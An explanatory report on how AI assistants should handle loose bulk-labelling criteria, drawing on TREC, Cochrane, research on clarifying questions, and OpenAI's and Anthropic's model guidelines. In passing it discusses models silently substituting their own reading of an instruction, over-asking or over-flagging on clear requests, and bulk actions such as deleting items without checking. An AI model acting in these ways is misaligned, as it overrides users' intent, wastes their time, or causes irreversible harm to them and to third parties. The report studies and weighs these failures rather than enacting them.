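Researchers who test search engines need to know which documents a good engine should find. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which has people label documents for this purpose. The rules in NIST's *Data* (2000) sound a lot like "relates at all", because a document is relevant if any piece of it is relevant, however small that piece is compared with the rest.

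However, TREC pairs the rule with a test of usefulness. The labeller imagines writing a report on the topic and asks whether they would use information from the document. Somebody writing a report on climate change might well use the sentence about Bordeaux vintages. They would not use the fractions worksheet, and probably would not use the remark about river flows, which contains no new information. Only a small part of a document has to be relevant, but that part must be useful for the report. The rule is therefore close to "discusses" in the table above, although its wording suggests "mentions".

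A "relates at all" criterion lets in a lot of marginal material. Sormunen (2002), in *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC*, reports on a project that relabelled documents for 38 topics on a four-point scale. About half of the documents that TREC had counted as relevant were only marginally relevant, with little information on the topic. If an assistant reproduced TREC's labels on those topics perfectly, a user who wanted only substantial documents would measure its precision at about 50% and might conclude that it was a poor tool.

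*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes newer test collections that grade relevance more finely, on four levels, but don't describe what the searcher wanted beyond the query, which leaves more room for interpretation. The researchers relabelled a 2019 TREC collection and reproduced the earlier finding that disagreement between labellers has little effect on comparisons between search systems. The finding is less helpful to someone who will act on each label, because disagreements can average out over many queries without any particular label being corrected.

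The ladder of criteria also has a weakness under the usefulness test, because moving from "any link" to "mainly about" shortens the list without necessarily making it more useful. Saracevic, in *Inconsistent Relevance Judgments*, distinguishes "aboutness", which underlies library catalogues, from relevance, which underlies search. The cement kiln paper is not about climate change, but an engineer looking for ways to cut industrial emissions would want it more than the study of alpine flowers. *Relevance behaviour in TREC* lists some factors that can affect relevance judgements, including what the searcher already knows and the task they are doing. A criterion like "relates at all to climate change" includes none of these.

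### When a wide criterion makes sense

Medical reviewers also include generously at first. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, selects studies in two stages. Its training slides, *Selecting studies* (2022), advise reviewers to read titles and abstracts first, ask whether each study *could* meet all the criteria, and remove the obviously irrelevant ones "but be inclusive". Reviewers then get the full reports of the remaining studies and ask whether each one *does* meet all the criteria.

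Cochrane's reviewers are inclusive in a different way from a user who writes "relates at all". They write their criteria in advance and use the same ones at both stages, but they don't have to be as sure at the first stage that a study meets them, since an abstract may leave out the deciding detail. The user's criterion is itself broad, and an assistant could be completely certain that the cement kiln meets it.

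The argument for relaxing the required confidence is easy to put in numbers. Let p be the probability that an item belongs, m the cost of missing an item that does, and w the cost of marking one that doesn't. Marking the item has an expected cost of (1 − p)·w, and leaving it unmarked has an expected cost of p·m. Marking is therefore cheaper when

p > w / (w + m).

If missing a relevant study does as much harm as 50 unnecessary readings, reviewers should keep any study with more than a 1/51 (about 2%) chance of being relevant. When nobody will check the label, the harm of wrongly marking an item depends on what happens to that item, rather than on the few minutes it takes to read it. If wrongly cancelling a grant is four times as bad as wrongly leaving one in place, the assistant should be at least 80% sure that a grant meets the criterion before marking it.

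A second reader can correct for a wide criterion only by applying a narrower one. The psalter relates to climate change through some chain of connections, so a careful colleague who asks the same question will give the same answer. Cochrane's full-text stage works because reviewers have precise criteria to apply. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study qualifies, although a second person is only desirable at the title-and-abstract stage. The slides suggest that when two reviewers disagree, their discussion may reveal gaps in the criteria. A single model that labels a whole file has no second reviewer to help find those gaps.

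Reviewers accept very low precision before this stage because missing a study is harder to correct than wrongly including one. *Search strategy development* explains that a search that catches more of the relevant studies also tends to bring in more irrelevant ones, and it reports that about 3% precision was typical across 94 health reviews. At that rate, someone has to discard roughly 970 of every 1,000 search results.

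A maximally inclusive criterion is a reasonable choice when missing a relevant item is a serious problem and someone will recheck the marked items against a stricter test. It also has to exclude enough items to be worth applying. An assistant that marks everything has perfect recall, but its precision equals the base rate, and the second reader still has to read every item.

The same criterion is a bad choice when the label is final or the next person will only glance at it. A historian who wants to browse anything that relates at all to climate change loses a little time on articles about coal mines. If an editor uses the same criterion to decide which articles to delete, those articles disappear from the archive. An assistant can't tell these two users apart from the wording of the criterion alone.

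### When the user means "at all"

One might object that this second-guesses a user who was clear. Someone who writes "at all" probably added those words for a reason. An assistant that reads them as "substantially" without saying so is ignoring an instruction, and it may leave out the marginal items the user hoped to find.

The objection is right about the strength of the connection. If someone asks whether it rained at all last night, the answer is yes even if only a few drops fell. Likewise, an assistant with this criterion should mark the dam sensor and the fractions worksheet, even if both seem trivial. If it thinks the results will be too broad to be useful, it can apply the criterion and flag the problem, but it shouldn't quietly substitute a stricter criterion.

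"At all" lowers the amount required without changing what counts. If someone asks whether it rained at all, and only the neighbour's sprinkler wet the path, the answer is still no. Likewise, an assistant can't tell from "relates at all" whether "climate change" includes the ice ages, or whether a survey about heat pumps belongs to the subject.

An assistant might guess that a user who wants weak connections also wants the category read as widely as possible. That guess is sensible for the historian, who can skip useless results, but poor for the editor, who may have written "at all" only to make sure that no article on the subject slipped through and would be dismayed to lose a paper on glaciers 20,000 years ago.

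## Whether models notice a vague request and ask about it

The historian and the editor could each explain what they want in a sentence if the assistant asked. To benefit from the explanation, the assistant has to notice that the criterion is vague, decide to ask, write a question that brings out the missing detail, and apply the answer. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all four only 41% of the time.

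Researchers have mostly studied these steps with short factual questions, because a program can check the answers.

### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that can recognise an ambiguous question also ask about it. They sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of questions people typed into Google. Annotators had found several readings for 575 of them and one for the other 425. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

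In the study, ten models first responded to the questions, then judged whether each question was ambiguous, explained why and listed the possible readings. Another model, GPT-5 nano, read the responses to the questions and recorded whether each contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. A response could contain both an answer and a clarifying question. The table gives the results for questions presented without supporting text.

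| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
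| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Every model except GPT-4 recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. GPT-4o recognised four in five and asked about one in 200. The models almost never refused either, so they usually just answered one reading of the question.

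Several of these models were poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones ambiguous, which is close to guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated the two groups best, with a gap of 24 percentage points. The task's wording may have led models to call more clear questions ambiguous, because its definition of an ambiguous question included any that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which covers most questions if read broadly. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more often than any other model, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones.

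The low asking rates may also be due to the prompts rather than a failing in the models. Su and Cardie's prompt told the models to answer the question directly, so a model that asked something instead was departing from its instructions. Fox's prompt about the humanities grants was stricter and required each reply to start with "Yes." or "No."

Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but they also made clarifying questions rarer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Most of the OpenAI models almost never asked for clarification even without the passages. Haiku's rate on clear questions fell from 5.4% to 0.5%, so with the passages it asked for clarification more often on ambiguous questions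 than on clear ones.

Six of the ten models recognised fewer ambiguous questions with the passages than without them, and four recognised more. Su and Cardie think that supporting text mainly acts as a cue that a question is answerable. That would explain why the passages could improve the answers while making the models less likely to ask, but the study doesn't test this explanation separately.

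Su and Cardie also had GPT-5 sort the models' reasons for calling a question ambiguous. The models cited shared names more often than people did, and cited scope, meaning how much of a subject the question covers, less often. The scope of "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is unclear because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. A criterion like "relates at all to climate change" leaves its scope similarly open. However, the comparison covers only ambiguous questions that the model had already judged ambiguous, so it doesn't show how often models fail to notice unclear scope.

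### What newer models do

The newest of the ten models, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025, and all ten were out of date by the time the paper appeared. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on ambiguous questions. Each model could ask a simulated user up to five clarifying questions before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 1.4 questions per conversation and identified the user's meaning 84% of the time. GPT-5 Mini averaged 1.2 questions and succeeded 77% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 1.1 and succeeded 73% of the time.

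Ta and colleagues built the whole test around clarification, so these numbers don't show how often models ask unprompted. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2 questions per conversation in this test, but asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's. Ta and colleagues kept only questions whose ambiguity is visible from the wording, which probably explains some of the difference, but hardly all of it. GPT-4.1 was able to ask in both tests, and whether it did seems to have depended mostly on the set-up.

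Models that ask more questions do not always understand the user better. K2-Think V2 asked roughly four questions per conversation and identified the user's meaning 74% of the time, less often than Gemini, which asked 1.4 questions per conversation.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to ordinary work, in which deep research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. To learn what people leave out of their requests, Wen, Dong and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and found 176 cases in which a researcher had reworded a request and added information. The added information concerned scope, such as a time period or population, in 45% of the cases, technical terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. Some requests had lacked more than one of these.

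Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test requests and gave them to three agents, one of which ran on GPT-5.4. The agents often failed to notice that anything was missing, and even when they did, they often went ahead without asking. Their searches relied less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training. The reports met the original request less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before. A user who checked the sources would therefore not have noticed that the report answered a different question from the one they had in mind.

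None of the work cited here measures how often the leading models of late 2026 ask without encouragement.

### Why training may discourage questions

Most assistants are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible replies and the model is pushed towards the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculated that this teaches models to guess what the user meant instead of asking. A rater who sees only the next reply has to compare a complete answer with a question that hasn't yet led to one. The answer may depend on a guess, but a rater who would have made the same guess has no reason to object.

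They proposed rating a reply by what happens after the user responds. Suppose a request has three equally common readings. A direct answer satisfies one user in three, so a clarifying question that leads to the right answer for all of them scores higher. When the two score the same, they prefer the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

Zhang and colleagues compared answering directly with asking a question first, using small models and simulated users. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the expected ones. A version of Llama 3 that always answered directly scored 24.8, and a version trained on examples to ask a question first scored 31.5. Further training on conventional ratings of single replies left the second version at 30.9, while training on the outcome after the user's reply raised it to 36.5.

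This suggests that conventional ratings are poor at identifying useful questions. It doesn't show that those ratings stopped models from asking, because all three question-asking versions asked every time. When Zhang and colleagues let a version of Llama 2 choose between asking and answering, its choices matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. Su and Cardie also blame rewards that favour immediate answers, but they don't test that explanation either. It is plausible, but none of these studies checked it against a commercial assistant's training data.

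### Using disagreement between models as a warning

A system could detect vague requests without relying on one model's judgement of them. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, start from the observation that different models tend to agree about a clear request and diverge on an unclear one. Five models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. It then measures how spread out they are with entropy:

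E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when all five answers agree, 0.50 when one model's answer differs from the other four, and 1.61 when all five differ. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.45, so one differing answer is enough to suggest that the request needs clarifying.

Entropy can be high for a request that is clear enough, if models still give different answers, and low for one that lacks something essential, if they make the same assumption. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model judge whether the request is complete, and a further model settle any conflict between that judgement and the entropy.

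The system then drafts three questions, each about a different missing detail. It simulates a user's reply to each question and has the five models answer the request again with that reply added. It keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. This takes many model calls, but only while preparing the training data. Yang and colleagues used about 10,000 of the resulting examples to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which makes the decision alone in one call.

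On three test sets, the trained model correctly decided whether to ask a clarifying question for 82%, 87% and 65% of requests, compared with 56%, 83% and 53% for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without this training. In a comparison on one of the test sets, choosing questions by their effect on entropy raised the share of questions about the right missing detail from 43% to 55%.

The same idea could work for screening. A user could have several models label a sample of the items, and if the labels differ a lot, the criterion is probably loose. But agreement wouldn't show that the criterion is clear. If every model accepts any link as meeting "relates at all to climate change", they will all mark the psalter paper and the entropy of their labels will be zero.

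### Rewarding questions only when they are needed

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained small models to ask at the right time and to ask something useful, with a separate reward for each. Their main test set contains questions about financial tables. One is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", where the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. During training, the model can question a simulated user who knows which year is meant.

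The reward for timing depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. If it answers a clear request without asking, it scores zero for timing but still earns the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

The reward for usefulness measures how much the user's reply helps. A second model, which doesn't change during training, estimates how likely the correct answer is with the reply and without it:

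gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

Suppose the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6. The gain is log 3, or about 1.1, and the model receives 0.3 times that amount. A general question such as "Could you provide more context?" earns little, because the user may repeat the request. In an example from the paper, that question led to a wrong figure, while "Which period are you asking about?" led to the right one.

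The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The answer score measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Version | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose whether to ask | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.581 |
| Also rewarded for correct answers | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
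| Correct answers and usefulness | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Correct answers and timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

With prompting alone, the model asked about clear requests more often than about ambiguous ones. Training on example conversations improved its answers, but it never asked questions. The timing reward had by far the largest effect on how often it asked, and adding the usefulness reward improved the answers that followed.

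The version rewarded for correct answers complicates Zhang and colleagues' explanation. It had a user who would reply, and its reward depended on the final answer rather than on a rater's opinion of its next message, yet it asked about only 8.7% of the ambiguous requests. Judging replies by their outcome may therefore not be enough to get a model to ask. One possible reason is that this model started out never asking, so it had few chances to learn that asking could increase its reward.

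Even the best version asked many unnecessary questions. It asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous requests and 26.0% of the clear ones. Because about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, only about 39% of its questions concerned ambiguous requests. The screening model in the first section had low precision for the same reason. The method also needs a dataset with ambiguous requests already labelled, and Li and colleagues tried it only on small models with cooperative simulated users.

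### Questions that the user can answer

An assistant can ask about a real gap in a request and still get no useful reply. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem using bug reports, because a project's own tests show whether an AI agent has fixed the bug. They rewrote real reports to leave out some of the details. In a sample of 700 shortened reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

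Error messages and other evidence of what had gone wrong were the details most strongly linked to success. Their link was about three times as strong as that of descriptions of what the program should have done, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this ranking is tentative.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues treated the full report as a record of what the user knew, to find out which questions users could answer. The answerable questions tended to be requests for things a user could see or copy, such as an error trace or a version number. The question "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the program's internal workings, which someone reporting a bug is unlikely to know.

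They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write better questions. They rewarded it for not asking about details already in the report, avoiding stock questions, asking what the user could answer, and targeting the details that mattered most. On 250 shortened reports, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without asking questions, 35.6% with an average of 5.1 questions from GPT-5, and 36.8% with an average of 3.0 questions from the trained model. The last two results differ by only three bugs, so the trained model's advantage is that it asks fewer questions. With the full reports, the agent fixed 41.6%.

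Training without the reward for answerable questions lowered the success rate to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think useless exchanges clutter the agent's instructions.

Someone with a loose screening criterion may be in a similar position to someone reporting a bug. They may struggle to say exactly what counts as "climate change", but they can probably say whether the heat pump survey does. If the finding carries over to screening, asking about one or two actual items should get a better reply than asking the user to define the category.

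In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested their trained assistant on both people and simulated users. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details from each, and turned the rest into short requests for an image. The assistant questioned a simulated user that had the full description but volunteered nothing. The assistant's reward was the share of the missing details it recovered.

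Training improved the assistant's questions without making it better at guessing. When it had to ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 15% before and 14% after.

When Pranav M R and colleagues let the trained assistant choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few, and its recovery rate fell by 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the training and the simulated user's patience.

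Seventy-six people then tried to recreate photographs by writing a request and answering the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per image with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, but each round took less time and the final descriptions matched the photographs more closely.

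This is encouraging evidence that training with simulated users can help real users. But the participants could look at the photograph while they answered, whereas someone who asks for grants related to DEI may still be working out what the category means.

### Applying the reply

Users may answer even a good question poorly. Ta and colleagues repeated their test with simulated users who answered vaguely or contradicted themselves. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked an average of 1.1 questions with a cooperative user, 2.0 with a vague one and 2.3 with a contradictory one. Its success rate was 71% with the cooperative user and 67% with each of the others. Llama 4 Maverick also asked more questions when the answers were poor, but its success rate stayed at about 77%.

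Vague replies seem likely in screening, because the person replying also wrote the vague criterion. If ChatGPT had asked Fox what he meant by DEI and he had replied that he wanted anything related to DEI, his answer would not have clarified the criterion. Asking whether the Colfax Massacre documentary counted would probably have shown that he thought a focus on one race was enough.

In a bulk task, the user's reply also has to affect every label. If an agent sends each row to a model in a separate call, the agent must add the clarified criterion to the prompt for those calls. Otherwise the model will keep applying the original wording.

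### From single questions to bulk labelling

None of the studies cited here tests whether a model given many items and a loose criterion asks what the criterion means. The grants case can't show this either, because the format Fox required discouraged such questions.

Su and Cardie's results with Wikipedia passages give one reason to expect that models will rarely ask about a vague criterion. A screening prompt contains an item's text as well as the criterion, and that text nearly always offers something to base an answer on. A model might list several definitions if it were asked only what counts as DEI, but when it is also given the description of the flap book project, it can pick out the part about public access and immediately answer "Yes". The item's text may therefore make models less likely to ask about the criterion, much as the retrieved passages did.

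This is an inference, and differences between the two situations could matter. The Wikipedia passages helped answer the question, whereas the items are what the model has to judge. A borderline item might make a gap in the criterion easier to notice. Someone who reads "relates at all to climate change" on its own may see no problem until they reach the survey of heat pump buyers. A model that reads the whole file before labelling anything would see many such items, and might be more likely to ask than one that sees a single item per call.

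## Choosing between complying, flagging and asking

A clarifying question takes the user about the same time whether the file holds one item or ten thousand, while a misread criterion does more damage with every item. We can use this to estimate when a question is worth asking. Let

- p be the chance that the model's reading of the criterion is wrong,
- b the share of items whose label would change under the right reading,
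- N the number of items,
- c the cost of one wrong label, and
- k the cost of the question, including the wait for a reply.

A model that goes ahead without asking should expect p × b × N wrong labels. A question that settles the matter pays for itself when

p × b × N × c > k.

Switching from "any link" to "one step" changed three labels in the list of ten climate abstracts, so b = 0.3. If the model has a 40% chance of picking the wrong reading, the expected number of wrong labels in a file of 1,000 items is 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 120. For a single item, it is 0.12.

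The 120 wrong labels are an average. Six times in ten the model reads the criterion correctly and makes none of these errors, and four times in ten it misreads it and gets 300 labels wrong.

Suppose each wrong label takes somebody 89 seconds to fix, the time a person takes to screen a paper, and answering the question takes the user five minutes. The 120 wrong labels then take about three hours to fix, and at that error rate asking saves time for any file of more than about 28 items. These inputs are guesses, but with 1,000 items, asking would still save time even if the three-hour estimate were 35 times too high. With one item, asking would take five minutes of the user's time to save about 11 seconds on average, so the model should just guess.

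A large file alone doesn't justify a question. The criterion "published after 2020" is so hard to misread that p and b are both close to zero. The formula doesn't justify a long series of questions either. Suppose the first answer brings p and b down to 0.1 each. That still leaves an expected ten wrong labels, or about 15 minutes of work, so a second question is worth asking. If the second answer halves both numbers again, the remaining errors would take less than four minutes, and the model should start the task.

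### When the user can't answer, or isn't there

The formula assumes that the reply settles which reading the user meant. If it does so only with probability a, asking saves a × p × b × N × c. If half of replies are useful, asking prevents 60 wrong labels instead of 120. With 1,000 items and the figures above, asking is worthwhile even if only one reply in 35 is useful, so the risk of a vague reply is a poor reason not to ask on a big job. The assistant can reduce that risk by asking about particular items, which users can usually judge even when they can't define the category.

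A vague reply can also make things worse, because the model may take an answer like "anything related to it" as approval for the widest reading and drop the warning it would otherwise have given.

If a user starts a job at six in the evening and is away until nine the next morning, stopping to ask a question can delay the job overnight, so k is large. The model would do better to finish the job using one interpretation of the criteria, state that interpretation, keep the results easy to redo, and put its question at the top of the output.

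That is complying and flagging, and it can be as good a choice as asking even when the user is available to answer. Suppose a rerun takes the user ten minutes. The table gives the expected loss from each response for 1,000 items, using the numbers above. It assumes that a user who gets neither a flag nor a question never notices the misreading.

| Response | Chance that the user corrects a wrong reading | Expected cost |
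|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0% | 178 minutes |
| Comply and flag | 50% | 91 minutes |
| Comply and flag | 80% | 39 minutes |
| Ask first | 50% | 94 minutes |
| Ask first | 80% | 41 minutes |

If the user is equally likely to respond to a flag and to a question, flagging takes slightly less time on average. The question takes five minutes every time, whereas the rerun takes ten minutes but happens only when the model was wrong and the user says so. The case for asking first therefore depends on the risk that the user will skip a note above a finished list, which is easier than ignoring a question that stops the work until somebody replies, and on the fact that a rerun helps only if nobody has acted on the labels yet.

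### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives detailed instructions on unclear requests. When a user's intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, so it should not ask trivial questions. But if the user may have made a mistake, or the instruction seems at odds with their goal, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with significant consequences.

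One of OpenAI's examples is close to a screening task. A user asks the model to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and to delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the user the newsletter list first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. In the reply OpenAI counts as a violation, the model starts unsubscribing and deleting in bulk without showing what it will affect or asking about borderline cases.

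Under the October 2025 version, the model should ask clarifying questions only in an interactive setting. When a program will read the output, the model should return exactly what the request specifies and go ahead "even if there is some ambiguity in the query". It should assume it is talking to a person unless the request supplies a fixed output schema or includes an instruction such as "just the code, with no formatting".

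OpenAI uses a buggy function to illustrate when a model should flag a problem and when it should comply without comment. The function is meant to find the smallest number in a list, but it starts its search from zero, so it returns zero for any list of positive numbers. If a user in a chat asks the model to add type annotations (notes on what kind of data each variable holds), the model should add them and warn about the probable bug. If a developer asks for the modified code and nothing else, the model should leave the bug in and not mention it. A screening criterion that is far too broad is a similar kind of bug, so the model would also apply it without comment in a pipeline that accepts only labels.

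On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the other four values: minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also drops most of the detailed style guidance.

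The most relevant addition for screening is a section on context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. Preferences the model has inferred from context must never override explicit instructions from the same person or from someone with more authority. Suppose a user told the model last month to leave the ice ages out of a climate list. The model could reasonably start from that reading today, as long as it mentions doing so. But if the user now writes "at all", the model can't use last month's preference to justify dropping items with weak connections to the topic.

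*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that describes two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. Marking the psalter because the words technically allow it would be the first failure, and quietly changing "relates at all" to "is mainly about" would be the second.

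Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI has moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level, where nobody outside OpenAI can override it, to the user level. An editor can therefore override that default by writing "delete them all and don't check with me". Mowshowitz regrets the move but acknowledges it may change little in practice.

Another complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This seems true of one example that KIberblick describes, in which an agent pays the user's bills automatically but asks before paying a company whose bank details have changed. Almost anyone would ask in that situation. The example doesn't help much with a request for everything that relates at all to climate change, where the instruction is clear but may not serve the user's purpose.

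Askell and Carlsmith rely less on fixed rules. They mostly want Claude to use judgment, and favour firm rules where errors are severe enough to make predictability critical. They also worry that a model trained to follow a narrow rule can generalise it in unwanted ways. If Claude always had to recommend professional help, it might come to care more about "covering myself" than about the person it was talking to. A rule that made Claude warn about every vague criterion could have the same effect.

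Their standard of reading requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" rules out both marking the proof about prime numbers and dropping the fractions worksheet. It doesn't determine whether the user wants the survey of heat pump buyers, so Claude has to weigh the interruption of asking against the harm of getting it wrong.

Published rules describe what a company is aiming for. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. Those tests covered text-only conversations and left out agentic settings, where a model is most likely to act on a long list by itself.

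### The user's authority and the user's words

The best argument for simply complying is that the user decides what the list is for. Their criterion is an instruction, and a model should follow instructions unless something with more authority forbids it. The user doesn't have to explain why they want a broad list.

All of this is true, but it doesn't show that the model should stay quiet. Asking or flagging leaves the decision with the user. When the model silently picks one of three possible readings, it makes the decision itself, and the user may not know there was one to make. The argument does hold after the user has replied. If the model has explained that the criterion will catch passing mentions and the user says that's fine, the model should mark them and not raise the matter again. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but respects the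 user's final decision.

A related argument is that explicit words are better evidence of what someone wants than a model's theory about that person, and "at all" is explicit. But it specifies only how strong the connection must be, so it lowers p in the formula for disputes about passing mentions and doesn't change it for disputes about the ice ages.

A pipeline that expects "include" or "exclude" can't use a question. It may crash, skip the item, or treat anything other than "include" as an exclusion, in which case the model's attempt to be careful produces a wrong label. For single calls, this is a nearly decisive reason not to ask. It doesn't apply to a chat, and it barely applies to an agent that is about to write the pipeline, because the agent can ask before the first call goes out.

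### What a flag adds, and when it becomes noise

A flag takes the user a few seconds to read and doesn't delay the labels. It also makes the results more honest, because a column headed "climate-related" with 400 ticks suggests 400 articles about climate change, even if half of them mention it only once. The person who wrote the criterion may know better, but people forward lists to managers and other departments, often without the criterion.

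For that reason, a remark in the chat may not be enough. The model can put the warning in the file, for instance by heading the column "any mention of or direct link to climate change". A long heading is ugly, but it is hard to separate from the data. McDonald received ChatGPT's reasons without knowing where they came from or what question had produced them. A heading that included the question would at least have shown him what ChatGPT had been asked.

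If an assistant flagged every bulk task, people would stop reading the flags. OpenAI makes this point about confirmations, saying that users who are repeatedly asked to approve trivial actions learn to approve everything. A warning such as "Please note that this criterion may be broad" is true of many criteria and gives the reader nothing to act on.

A useful flag contains something the user didn't know. For example, "I marked 412 of the 1,000 articles, and about 160 of them only mention climate change in passing" shows the user how much the loose wording matters, so they can decide whether to care. The model can write that sentence only after looking at the items, which is one advantage of flagging over asking at the start. If only three of the 1,000 articles mention climate change in passing, the model can leave the flag out.

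Flagging can also be a way to avoid responsibility. If a model predicts that the user will delete 400 articles by mistake and only mentions this in a sentence at the end of its reply, it is being transparent but not very helpful.

### Errors that are hard to undo

A single misreading repeats across a whole file, and people who favour asking first usually start from this point. The repetition explains why N belongs in the formula, but it isn't enough to show that the assistant must ask before labelling. A uniform error is easy to fix if somebody catches it, because the model can relabel the whole file in minutes.

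Correcting the list takes minutes, but it doesn't reverse what the model has already done with the items. If the model has deleted the articles or sent rejection letters to the applicants, a flag comes too late, and only asking first or holding the action would have helped. OpenAI takes the same approach to unclear goals in agentic work and says the model should minimise the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. Options include backing up the data and doing a dry run, where the model shows what it would do without doing it.

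Even when a model only supplies labels and a person takes the irreversible step, the model shouldn't assume that the person will check the labels carefully unless it has some reason to think so. Sometimes the person does check, but in the grants case the judge found no sign of it.

The model usually can't tell whether a user will browse the marked items or delete them, which suggests asking "What will you do with the ones I mark?" rather than asking about definitions. The answer establishes c, the term in the formula that varies most between users, and nearly everyone can give one. Some will find the question nosy, so the model should save it for lists that could plausibly be used for or against somebody. A wrong label that doesn't harm the user may still lose an applicant a job, and OpenAI includes people other than the user among those the model should avoid disrupting.

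Models may also be bad at telling when a request is unclear. In Li and colleagues' experiments, even the best version asked most of its questions when the request was already clear enough. This is a serious objection when a user asks a single question, but it matters much less for a large batch, where a wrong guess can waste far more time than a clarifying question takes. If an unclear criterion wastes an expected 178 minutes, a five-minute question saves time on average once there is a 3% chance that the criterion is unclear. A model whose questions found a real problem only one time in three would be tiresome in conversation, but its questions would still be well worth asking before it screened 1,000 items.

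### Labelling a sample before asking

A user who sees the question "What do you mean by climate change?" may have no idea what the model is worried about. The model may not know either, since it hasn't read anything yet. It can find out by labelling a small sample under several readings, and then asking about the items on which the readings disagree. For a file of 1,000 articles it might go like this:

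1. Draw 50 articles at random. The first 50 rows won't do, because many files are sorted by date, department or program.
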